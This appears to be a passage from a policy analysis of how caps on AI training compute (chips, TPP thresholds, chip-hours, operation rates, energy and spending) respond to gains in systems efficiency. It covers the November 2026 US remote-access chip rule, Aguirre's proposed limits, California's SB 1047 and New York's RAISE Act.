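The United States adopted a TPP threshold in November 2026. Suppliers already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. It also requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives such a company access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The requirement covers customers with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

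Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts this at roughly 760 H100s. Dividing the threshold by the H100's 15,840 TPP gives about 758.

This rule sets a licensing threshold and does not limit the size of a training run. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that data centres in allied countries may still use American chips, and that the supplier needs a licence only above the threshold. Officials decide on each application individually, so a Chinese company can lawfully rent more than 12 million TPP with their approval. The rule applies equally to chips that run finished models, but exempts commercial systems that only rank or recommend content.

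The threshold does show how much training fits under a given amount of hardware. At 16 bits per number, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at peak. Over 90 days, a company that rents exactly this much and needs no licence could perform:

| Precision | Operations at 40% utilization | Operations at 60% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| FP8 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
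| FP4, on about 333 B200s | 9.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

In FP16, raising utilization from 40% to 60% increases the company's total computation from roughly three quarters of the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3 to slightly more than the full amount. The company would pass MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations after 26 days instead of 39. In FP4, the same improvement would take it past the EU's reporting threshold within the 90 days, at least on paper.

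The threshold also does not depend on how long the company keeps the chips. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year has access to about 11 million TPP, which is below the threshold, and uses 6.1 million chip-hours. A customer that rents 1,400 H100s for 30 days uses only 1.0 million chip-hours, but its supplier needs a licence because the customer has access to 22 million TPP. Ignoring duration makes sense if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from assembling large clusters, but as a limit on training, the threshold would favour developers willing to use fewer chips for longer.

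Splitting the work over several sites is another way to stay below the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that operators have networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company might rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and use its own software to spread a single training run across them. Regulators could argue that the software links the sites, but the definition seems to refer to operators' networks. This question matters more as such software improves. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding sites together among the key issues for industry to comment on in the interim rule.

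A foreign data centre can also need a new authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts using them to provide restricted access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A software upgrade does not trigger this requirement, because a tenant whose engineers double the useful operations it gets from 700 H100s still has the same access in TPP.

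ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing capacity. It also estimates that for every ten percentage points of this rented capacity that the rule stops, China's frontier computing capacity will fall a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. The estimate counts installed chips in large clusters, so it leaves out software improvements at Chinese companies, which could make up for part of the delay. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative and doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule fully. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times that the outcome depends on enforcement.

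An earlier American rule came closer to a quota on hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let suppliers send any one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips per calendar year under a licence exception for small amounts (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. Most countries outside a group of close allies would also have received a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025).

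An annual quota limits how many chips a recipient can buy each year, but not how many it can accumulate. A recipient that bought its full 1,700 H100s each year and kept them would have 5,100 after three years, and could use all of them for one run. If its utilization also rose from 40% to 60% over that period, it could perform 4.5 times as many operations in 90 days as it could with the first year's chips. The department never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the exception for small amounts among the provisions it removes.

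### Chip-hours

Under a cap on chip-hours, a developer can no longer increase a run's total computation by extending it, because a longer run must use proportionally fewer chips. A run of 2.16 million H100-hours performs 3.1 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilization and 4.6 × 10^24 at 60%, whether it uses 1,000 chips for 90 days or 500 chips for 180 days.

A developer can still gain slightly by training for longer on fewer chips, because chips in a smaller cluster usually spend less time exchanging results and so have higher utilization. If halving the cluster raised utilization from 40% to 44%, the same 2.16 million chip-hours would yield 3.4 × 10^24 operations. Developers under a chip-hour cap therefore benefit from training slowly on small clusters, whereas a cap on the number of chips favors long runs on the largest permitted cluster.

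Plain chip-hours count an hour on a B200 the same as an hour on an H100, so switching to B200s enlarges the run as much as it does under a plain chip count. The regulator can fix this by counting H100-equivalent hours, so that an hour on a B200 counts as 2.27 hours. Switching to lower precision can still enlarge the run, because an hour on an H100 counts the same in FP16 and FP8 but yields up to twice as many operations in FP8.

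The regulator also has to choose whether the cap counts hours reserved or hours used. Suppose broken chips and restarts stop the example run for 9 of its 90 days, so that utilization averages 40% overall but 44% on the other 81 days. If the cap counts reserved hours, the stoppages use up a tenth of the allowance, and engineers who eliminate them enlarge the run by 11%, to 3.4 × 10^24 operations. If the cap counts only hours in which the run makes progress, the developer can reach 3.4 × 10^24 operations even with the stoppages, and eliminating them only finishes the run sooner. Counting hours used therefore prevents reliability improvements from loosening the cap, but better kernels and compilers loosen it under either rule.

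Chips could eventually enforce such a cap themselves. Aguirre describes chips that work only while they hold a valid licence from a "governor", by default the company that sold them. Each licence would cover a certain amount of training, measured "in time, or FLOPs, or possibly tokens", after which the user would need a new one. If licences are measured in time, a developer who improves utilization from 40% to 60% gets 50% more operations out of each one. If they are measured in operations, the same improvement means the developer needs a new licence sooner.

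As under an operation cap, successive runs on the same model have to count together.

### Operations per second

A cap on operations per second may limit either the peak rate, which is what the hardware could do, or the achieved rate, which is what it actually does. Only a cap on the peak rate loosens as software improves.

The 1,000 H100s in the example have a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^17 FP16 operations per second. A cap at that level is the same as a cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents, and better software loosens both caps equally.

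The achieved rate at 40% utilization is 3.96 × 10^17 operations per second. If the regulator caps the rate at that level, a developer whose utilization rises to 60% has to switch off a third of the chips or slow them all down. A 90-day run therefore stays at 3.1 × 10^24 operations, and a 180-day run at 6.2 × 10^24, whether utilization is 40% or 60%. A regulator who capped the achieved rate and also limited the run to 90 days would in effect cap total operations.

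The table shows the run each cap allows, in units of 10^24 operations. None of the caps has its own time limit. Each of the last three columns shows the 90-day run at 60% utilization with one further change. The achieved-rate cap counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

| Cap | 90 days, 40% utilization | 90 days, 60% | 180 days, 60% | 90 days, 60%, FP8 | 90 days, 60%, B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
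| 1,000 chips | 3.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| 15.84 million TPP | 3.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 2.16 million chip-hours | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| Peak rate of 9.9 × 10^17 FP16 operations per second | 3.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| Achieved rate of 3.96 × 10^17 operations per second | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The regulator can make a peak-rate cap less sensitive to precision by rating each chip in its fastest format. An H100 then counts as 1,980 trillion operations per second and a B200 as 9,000 trillion. The cap has to be 1.98 × 10^18 operations per second to permit the example cluster of 1,000 H100s, which can perform 6.2 × 10^24 operations in FP8 in 90 days at 40% utilization. The developer could instead use 220 B200s under this cap, and they would perform the same number of operations in FP4. Under the TPP cap, switching to B200s in FP4 would have doubled that number.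 Rating by the fastest format therefore removes the gain from shorter formats on future chips, though developers can still use the formats their chips already have.

An achieved-rate cap is harder to apply, because someone has to measure how fast the chips are actually running instead of reading their specifications. Its effect also depends on the measurement period. If the cap applies at every moment, the developer cannot make up time lost to failures. A run that stops for 9 of its 90 days could reach only 2.8 × 10^24 operations, and preventing those stoppages would raise the total to 3.1 × 10^24. If the cap applies to the average over the whole run, the developer can make up for stoppages by running faster afterwards, so reliability work has no effect on the size of the run.

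### Aguirre's limits on total and rate

Aguirre proposes to limit the total number of operations, initially to 10^27, and their rate, initially to 10^20 operations per second. The limit on the total is meant to keep AI systems from becoming too powerful, and the rate limit is meant to keep them from working too fast. The rate limit applies to inference, the running of a finished model, so only the limit on the total is a training cap.

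The limit on total computation works like the operation caps in treaty drafts but counts more operations. Aguirre includes every computation that could have changed a model's output. If a model was trained on another model's answers, the count would therefore include the other model's training, but it would not include trial models that people discarded. Read literally, this definition also covers recomputation, because an error in a repeated step would change the result. But Aguirre says that for a single network trained on data from people, the total is the training computation "as customarily reported", which excludes recomputation.

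For the rate, Aguirre defines an achieved rate and then approximates it by the speed of the hardware. His definition takes the operations used to produce an output and divides them by the time since the previous one. For a model that runs steadily, he equates this with the total speed of the cluster. If that means peak speed, the difference is large:

- Under the definition, a developer could run one system on about 253,000 H100s at 40% utilization. At 60%, the same limit would permit only 168,000, since each chip does more.
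- Under the approximation, the developer could use about 101,000 H100s at any utilization. Better software would raise the achieved rate from 4 × 10^19 operations per second to 6 × 10^19.

The gap widens at low utilization, which is common when a model generates text because the chip has to fetch all the active parameters from memory for each new token. At 10% utilization, the definition would permit about a million H100s, ten times as many as the approximation. A regulator could apply the stricter approximation without measuring anything, but software that raises utilization would let the permitted chips do more computation.

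Aguirre's example implementation of the limits also contains a trigger based on hardware alone. A fast-connected cluster "capable of executing" 10^18 operations per second would need regular permission from a remote governor. This is a peak rate, so utilization doesn't affect which clusters need permission. A developer just below the trigger still gets more out of its cluster as its software improves.

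The trigger also depends on numerical precision, which Aguirre does not specify. He estimates that 10^18 operations per second corresponds to about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second in FP16, so his H100 estimate is right for that format. A B200 reaches about 10^16 only in FP4, and it would take about 440 of them to reach the trigger in FP16. The 1,000 H100s have a total TPP of 15.8 million and the 100 B200s only 3.6 million, so the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million lies between two clusters that Aguirre treats as equal.

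Limiting both the total operations in a training run and the rate at which they are performed would eliminate the 30 days that higher utilization saves under an operation cap alone. If the regulator also capped the achieved rate at 3.96 × 10^17 operations per second, the example run would take 90 days at any utilization. Better software would still free 333 of the 1,000 chips, and the developer could use them for experiments during the main run unless another limit covered them.

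## Caps on energy and on spending

Higher utilization allows a larger training run under an energy cap, but the gain is smaller than under a cap on chip-hours because busier chips draw more power. Under a spending cap, the developer in the example gains the full 50%, and changes in prices or accounting can allow a still larger run without any engineering.

### Operations per joule

The run that an energy cap permits is

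**allowed run = energy × operations per joule**

A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's useful operations per joule equal its useful operations per second divided by its power draw in watts. In the example, each H100 does 3.96 × 10^14 useful operations per second and draws 400 W, which gives 9.9 × 10^11 operations per joule. The cap of 864 MWh is 3.1 × 10^12 joules, which is just enough for the run of 3.1 × 10^24 operations.

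A chip draws some power even while it waits for data. Suppose that an H100 draws 200 W at rest and that its draw rises in a straight line to the rated 700 W at full utilization:

**power = 200 W + 500 W × utilization**

The chip then draws 400 W at 40% utilization and 500 W at 60%. The higher utilization gives 50% more useful operations per second for 25% more power. Operations per joule rise by a factor of 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2, so the allowed run grows to 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which the 1,000 chips complete in 72 days. Even 100% utilization would enlarge the run only 1.43 times, compared with 2.5 times under a cap on chip-hours.

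The 200 W and 500 W figures are illustrative. The important quantity is the power a chip draws regardless of how much work it does, which the table varies while keeping the total at 400 W at 40% utilization.

| Draw at rest | Draw at 60% utilization | Growth of the allowed run | Allowed run at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 W | 600 W | none | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 100 W | 550 W | 9% | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 200 W | 500 W | 20% | 3.7 × 10^24 |
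| 300 W | 450 W | 33% | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 400 W | 400 W | 50% | 4.6 × 10^24 |

In the last row, power draw doesn't depend on the work, so the energy cap behaves exactly like a cap on chip-hours. A regulator would need power measurements from real training runs to know which row is closest to reality.

### Engineering that saves energy directly

A chip waiting for data from its memory still uses energy to fetch it, which the straight line ignores by treating all waiting as idle time. Fetching a number from main memory takes far more energy than multiplying it, so kernels that move less data save energy even when they don't make the run faster. Suppose 100 W of the chip's 500 W goes to main memory and a new kernel halves the traffic. The chip then draws 450 W, and the allowed run grows from 3.7 × 10^24 to 4.1 × 10^24 operations. Under a chip-hour cap, this kernel would enlarge the run only if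 it also saved time.

Removing recomputation also brings its full gain under an energy cap, because a chip uses energy for every operation it executes, useful or not. With full recomputation, a chip at 40% utilization executes operations at 53% of its peak speed. If engineers eliminate the repeated work and keep the chip equally busy, utilization rises to 53% while the power draw stays about the same. The allowed run grows by a third, as it would under a cap on chip-hours. Engineering that reduces waiting, by contrast, gains less under an energy cap than under a chip-hour cap.

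Lower precision saves energy because shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement. If an H100 draws the same power in FP8 as in FP16 at a given utilization, it does twice as many operations per joule. The 864 MWh then allow 6.2 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilization and 7.4 × 10^24 at 60%. More extreme formats could save more, but BitNet's 38-fold energy saving applies only to arithmetic. Chips also use energy for memory, networking and waiting, so the allowed run would grow by much less than 38-fold.

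Newer chips also loosen an energy cap, though less than they loosen a plain chip-hour cap. NVIDIA rates the B200 at about 1,000 W. If it draws the same share of its rating as the H100, the energy cap permits 4.9 × 10^24 operations on B200s at 40% utilization. A cap of 2.16 million chip-hours permits 7.0 × 10^24 operations on the same chips at the same utilization.

The developer can also save energy by running its chips more slowly, since slower circuits can work at a lower voltage. Suppose it lowers both speed and voltage by 10% while utilization is 60%. The part of the power draw that depends on work falls by 27%, from 300 W to 219 W, because it is proportional to speed times the square of the voltage. Operations per joule rise by about 7%, and the run grows to 4.0 × 10^24 operations over 86 days. Under a chip-hour cap, the same slowdown would shrink the run by 10%.

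### Servers and cooling

So far, the energy cap has covered only the chips. Epoch AI's multipliers imply another 574 W per H100 for the rest of the server, including its fans, and a further 8% for the building. The table assumes the 574 W stays constant whatever the chips are doing.

| Energy counted | Draw per chip at 40% | Draw per chip at 60% | Cap that just permits the example run | Allowed run at 60% |
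|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 400 W | 500 W | 864 MWh | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Whole servers | 974 W | 1,074 W | 2,100 MWh | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Servers and building | 1,052 W | 1,160 W | 2,270 MWh | 4.2 × 10^24 |

Counting whole servers raises the gain from higher utilization from 20% to 36%, because a larger share of the power doesn't depend on the chips' work. In practice, fans speed up when chips get hotter, so the gain would be somewhat smaller.

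Counting cooling energy toward the cap barely changes the gain from better kernels, but it lets the developer enlarge the run by improving the building. A developer who moved from a data centre with 50% overhead to one with 8% could train with 39% more operations on the same chips and software. A cap that includes cooling also favours data centres in cold places.

### Energy per run and power per site

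A limit in megawatt-hours restricts the energy a training run can use, while a limit in megawatts restricts how much power a site can draw at once. The example cluster draws 0.4 MW, counting only the chips. If a regulator limits the site to an average of 0.4 MW, a developer with 60% utilization can run 800 chips. They perform 3.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, the same as under the energy cap, but 7.4 × 10^24 in 180 days. To work as a training cap, a power limit therefore needs a time limit and has to cover every site that takes part in a run.

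The effect of utilization depends on whether the power limit applies to the average or the peak. Chips in a training run often calculate together and then wait together. If each chip draws 700 W while calculating and 200 W while waiting, its average draw at 60% utilization is 500 W, but the peak for 1,000 chips is 0.7 MW at any utilization. A limit of 0.7 MW on the peak would allow the same 1,000 chips after the software improves, and a 90-day run would grow by the full 50%. Engineers could enlarge the run further by staggering the chips' work, which would lower the peak and make room for more chips.

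None of the treaty drafts and other proposals discussed so far caps training by energy, although inspectors could use power readings to check other caps. The EU requires developers to disclose energy consumption but does not limit how much a training run can use. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, quotes a description of the AI Act under which developers of models above 10^25 operations must "provide information on the energy consumption of their models". Annex XI of the Act also covers smaller general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, and requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption.

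When a provider doesn't know the energy consumption, Annex XI lets it estimate the figure from the computing resources used. That is reasonable for disclosure, but in a cap it would change the metric. If developers multiplied chip-hours by a standard wattage, the energy cap would become a chip-hour cap, and higher utilization would enlarge the run by 50%. Multiplying operations by a standard energy per operation would instead make it an operation cap, under which higher utilization would not enlarge the run.

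### Price per chip-hour

Under a spending cap that covers only computing,

**allowed run = budget / price per chip-hour × operations per chip-hour**

At $2 per chip-hour, the developer can rent 2.16 million chip-hours with $4.32 million. Each chip-hour provides 1.43 × 10^18 useful operations at 40% utilization and 2.14 × 10^18 at 60%. The allowed run therefore grows from 3.1 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^24 operations, a factor of 1.5, because a rented chip costs the same regardless of utilization.

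A lower price, like better software, lets a spending cap permit more computation. If an H100-hour falls from $2 to $1.50, the budget permits 4.1 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilization and 6.2 × 10^24 at 60%. Prices can rise when chips are scarce, which would tighten the cap. Heim notes that the price of computing has improved more slowly than algorithms, so falling prices would probably erode a spending cap more slowly than algorithmic progress.

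The choice of chip matters less under a spending cap than under a chip-hour cap, because faster chips usually cost more to rent. If a B200 cost $3.50 an hour, switching to B200s would allow a 30% larger run under a spending cap, but a run more than twice as large under a plain chip-hour cap. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares H100s with the older A100s at early 2024 prices. He assumes $2 an hour and 40% utilization in FP8 for the H100, and $0.80 an hour and 60% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic for the A100. A run of 10^26 operations then costs about $69 million on H100s and $119 million on A100s. At those prices, a cap of $100 million would permit 1.4 × 10^26 operations on H100s and 8.4 × 10^25 on A100s.

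If the developer owns its chips, the regulator has to decide what an hour on them costs. Suppose an H100 with its share of the server costs $40,000, runs continuously, and uses electricity that costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table shows what $4.32 million permits under each accounting rule, leaving out smaller costs such as repairs.

| Accounting rule | Cost per chip-hour at 40% | Allowed run at 40% | Allowed run at 60% |
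|---|---|---|---|
| Market rent | $2.00 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Purchase price spread over four years, plus electricity | $1.25 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| Purchase price spread over six years, plus electricity | $0.87 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Electricity only, once the developer has written off the chips | $0.11 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^25 |

Spreading the purchase price over six years instead of four enlarges the run by 44%, nearly as much as the improvement in utilization does. If only electricity counts toward the spending cap, it is in effect an energy cap, and higher utilization enlarges the run by 36%.

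A developer that belongs to a cloud company has even more freedom, because it may pay its parent an internal price that the two companies set themselves. If they cut that price from $2 to $1, the largest run the cap allows doubles, even though no chip or program has changed. A cloud company that invests in a developer could also give it discounted computing in return for shares.

A regulator can prevent this by using market prices for everyone. Fixing the price at $2 per H100-hour would also remove the effect of falling rents, but the cap would then be a chip-hour cap expressed in dollars.

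### Salaries

If the cap also covers salaries, the developer has to pay for better software out of the same budget. Raising utilization from 40% to 60% cuts the cost of the original run from $4.32 million to $2.88 million. The developer could therefore spend up to $1.44 million, a third of the budget, on the engineers who achieve this and still afford a run as large as the original. If the engineers cost $500,000, the remaining $3.82 million pays for 4.1 × 10^24 operations, a gain of 33% instead of 50%.

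Counting salaries makes little difference under a large cap, because a better kernel doesn't cost more to write for a bigger run. With a budget of $100 million, the same $500,000 in salaries would leave a gain of 49%. Developers can also use published kernels such as FlashAttention without paying anyone to write them. When engineers improve software that several runs share, the regulator has to decide how much of their pay to count toward each run.

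### The dollar test in SB 1047

American legislators have used computing costs to set thresholds, though not caps. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and undergo audits. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models expected to perform similarly. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics worried that many models would soon pass the operation threshold and that the performance test would eventually cover smaller models.

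Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, responded by replacing the performance test with a dollar test. The post *sb 1047 is weakened* calls this the change that severely weakened the bill. To be covered, a newly trained model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. "We're not looking to cover startups," Wiener says in Transformer's *Wiener*. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept both tests. Developers would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so owning chips or getting a discount would not have changed the cost that counted.

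Systems efficiency would have made a difference. The table shows how many operations $100 million buys on H100s.

| Training run | At $2 per chip-hour | At $1 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| FP16, 40% utilization | 0.7 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| FP16, 60% utilization | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| FP8, 40% utilization | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| FP8, 60% utilization | 2.1 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^26 |

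For models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the dollar test determines whether the bill would have applied. Training a model in FP16 with just over 10^26 operations costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, so the bill would have covered it. At 60% utilization, the same training costs $94 million, and the developer would have had none of the bill's duties.

This calculation assumes that developers could use their own utilization rates. The definition refers to the cost of a "quantity of computing power" but leaves open how to convert operations into dollars. A regulator might have used an industry average instead. Better kernels at a single developer would then not have changed that developer's position, though progress across the industry would have.

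Exempting models that became cheap to train suited Wiener's purpose, because startups would be the ones training them. The same exemption would be a defect in a cap meant to limit capability.

The dollar test would also have limited the state's ability to tighten the rules, because from 2027 an agency could have changed the operation threshold but not the $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June 2024, points out that the legislature might have to change the law if models trained with 10^26 operations became dangerous and cost less than $100 million. Training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million in FP16 at 40% utilization, so the dollar test would have exempted it even if the agency had lowered the operation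 threshold. The final bill would also have raised the $100 million with consumer price inflation from 2026, even though the cost of computing tends to fall.

In August 2024, Wiener added a $10 million test for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents it as permanent protection for open-source developers, because no agency could change the amount. The final bill also required at least 3 × 10^25 operations before a fine-tuned version counted as a new covered model. That much computation costs $42 million in FP16 at 40% utilization, so the price would have had to fall more than fourfold before the $10 million test mattered.

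Systems efficiency would even have reduced the fines. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the California Legislature set the maximum fine at 10% of the market cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Raising utilization from 40% to 60% would have lowered the maximum fine for a first violation from $28 million to $19 million for a model trained in FP16 with 2 × 10^26 operations.

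### The versions of New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislators also began with dollar tests and then replaced them. The table compares three versions of the state's RAISE Act. Distillation here means using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

| Version | Models covered | Developers with the main duties | Maximum fines for first and later violations |
|---|---|---|---|
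| Introduced, March 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Trained a covered model for more than $5 million and spent more than $100 million on covered models in total | 5% and 15% of computing costs |
| Passed, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Trained a covered model and spent more than $100 million on covered models in total | $10 million and $30 million |
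| Amended, 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million and $3 million |

As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) valued the computation used in training at average American cloud prices. The version that passed, New York State Senate bill 6953-B, narrowed this to the final training run and to published prices.

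Excluding spending before the final run could have determined whether the law covered a model. Clark multiplies his estimates by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster problems and other mistakes, which raises the cost of 10^26 operations on H100s from $69 million to $104 million. If most of the extra cost came from failed attempts before the final run, the model would have exceeded the $100 million threshold only if those attempts counted. If the problems occurred during the final run, better reliability engineering could have brought the cost below $100 million.

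Using published prices would have had the opposite effect, because large customers usually negotiate discounts. Clark's price of $2 includes such a discount. If the average published price were $4, his run of 10^26 operations would cost $139 million even without mistakes.

The $5 million test for distilled models came closest to a pure spending threshold, because it had no minimum number of operations. At $2 per chip-hour in FP16, a developer could have used 3.6 × 10^24 operations to distill a model at 40% utilization, or 5.3 × 10^24 at 60%, without the law covering it. The example run, at $4.32 million, would have been just below the limit.

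The test of a developer's total spending was less sensitive to efficiency. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes it as $100 million of annual spending, but the bill added up spending "in aggregate", with no yearly reset. A developer that kept training covered models would therefore still have reached $100 million, though better software would have delayed it.

The dollar tests never took effect. The text signed on 19 December 2025 still contained them, but Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders had already agreed to replace them with the revenue test (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul then signed the amendment (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026). The amended text counts operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer, and has no separate test for distilled models (New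 York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

The main reason for the change seems to have been consistency with California, not concern about cheaper computing. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition of a frontier model as tracking California's. California had stopped using training costs in Senate Bill 53, the successor to SB 1047. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an early draft of the bill had only an operation threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million.

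A revenue threshold is a better way to exempt startups because it measures the size of the company instead of the cost of one model, so a large company cannot avoid the duties by training more efficiently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends that policymakers be able to change a threshold's metric as well as its value. New York changed the metric in its law before the law took effect.

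## How much faster systems engineering has made training

The example assumes that engineers raise utilization from 40% to 60%, which enlarges the run by half under a cap on chips, chip-hours or computing costs. Published measurements suggest a gain of about this size is realistic on unchanged chips, especially if the developer also moves to lower precision. But none of the training runs described below reached 60% utilization, and software gains have a ceiling that does not apply to improvements in algorithms and chips.

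### Utilization in developers' reports

Developers usually report utilization as model FLOPs utilization (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) specifies that MFU should use the chip's peak performance at the run's numerical precision. Not all reports follow this convention, and some count recomputation as useful work.

Counting recomputation, the second difference, can raise reported utilization considerably. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reported 52% of peak performance for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s. Its formula for training time, reproduced in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), counts eight operations per parameter per token, so it includes a repeated forward pass. With the usual six, utilization was about 39%.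 *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes an image and video model whose utilization rose from 26% to 33% once its developers counted recomputation.

The table's figures exclude recomputation where the reports allow it. Google reported the figure for its PaLM model in 2022. The figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 comes second-hand from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* calculates the figure for the first LLaMA from Meta's reported training speed. The others come from the developers' own reports: *EngGPT2* (2026), the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and *MegaScale* (2024) and *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), which describe training systems at ByteDance.

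| Model or system | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter test, 2021 | 3,072 A100s | 39% |
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips | 46% |
| LLaMA 65B, 2023 | 2,048 A100s | 49% |
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters, 2024 | 12,288 chips of the A100's generation | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | Clusters of H100s | 38–43% |
| MegaScale-MoE, 352 billion parameters, 2025 | NVIDIA chips, several cluster sizes | 28–32% |
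| Image and video model, 2026 | 256 GB200s | 26% |
| EngGPT2, 2026 | Up to 512 chips | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| Beam, 2026 | B300s | 21% when running steadily, 18% on average |

Utilization is lower in the recent reports than in the older ones, but this does not mean systems engineering has got worse. Beam's developers measure utilization against the B300's peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format as fast as FP16. At 21%, each chip does about 470 trillion useful operations per second, compared with about 170 trillion for an A100 at 55%.

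Chips' peak speed has grown faster than the speed of some of their components. The B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100, but the circuits that calculate the exponentials needed for attention, and the memory closest to those circuits, are no faster. Engineers therefore have to find new optimizations with each generation to keep utilization from falling. Mixture-of-experts models make this harder because chips must send tokens to experts on other chips.

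Larger clusters also lower utilization. As ByteDance's engineers added chips to the MegaScale run without changing the amount of data per step, utilization fell from 59.1% to 55.2%. It fell from 32.5% to 27.9% in a similar test of MegaScale-MoE. The chips, models and cluster sizes in the table vary too much for us to estimate a growth rate for systems efficiency from it.

Comparisons on the same chips and model are more informative. On 12,288 chips, MegaScale raised utilization from about 41% with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's public training software, to 55%, so the same chip-hours yield a third more training. MegaScale-MoE trained 1.74 to 1.79 times as fast as Megatron-LM. A developer that had already adapted the public software to its own cluster would have gained less.

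Engineering can also compensate for weaker hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 in which NVIDIA had cut the speed of connections between chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with regulations (*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). DeepSeek's engineers avoided splitting individual matrix multiplications across chips, which requires fast connections, and overlapped the remaining communication with computation.

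### Faster kernels and faster runs

A large speedup in one kernel may shorten a whole training run only slightly. AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up only a small share of the training time. If a kernel accounts for a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times as fast, then

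**speed-up of the whole run = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)**

With *k* = 1.23 and a 1% saving, *s* is about 5%, so even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have shortened the run by only about that much. Under a chip-hour cap, the actual 1% saving would increase the example run from 3.08 × 10^24 to 3.11 × 10^24 operations.

Attention usually takes a larger share. When NVIDIA switched the inputs of its attention kernel from BF16 to FP8, the kernel ran up to 1.3 times as fast, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained 5% faster. By the same formula, attention had taken about a fifth of the training time.

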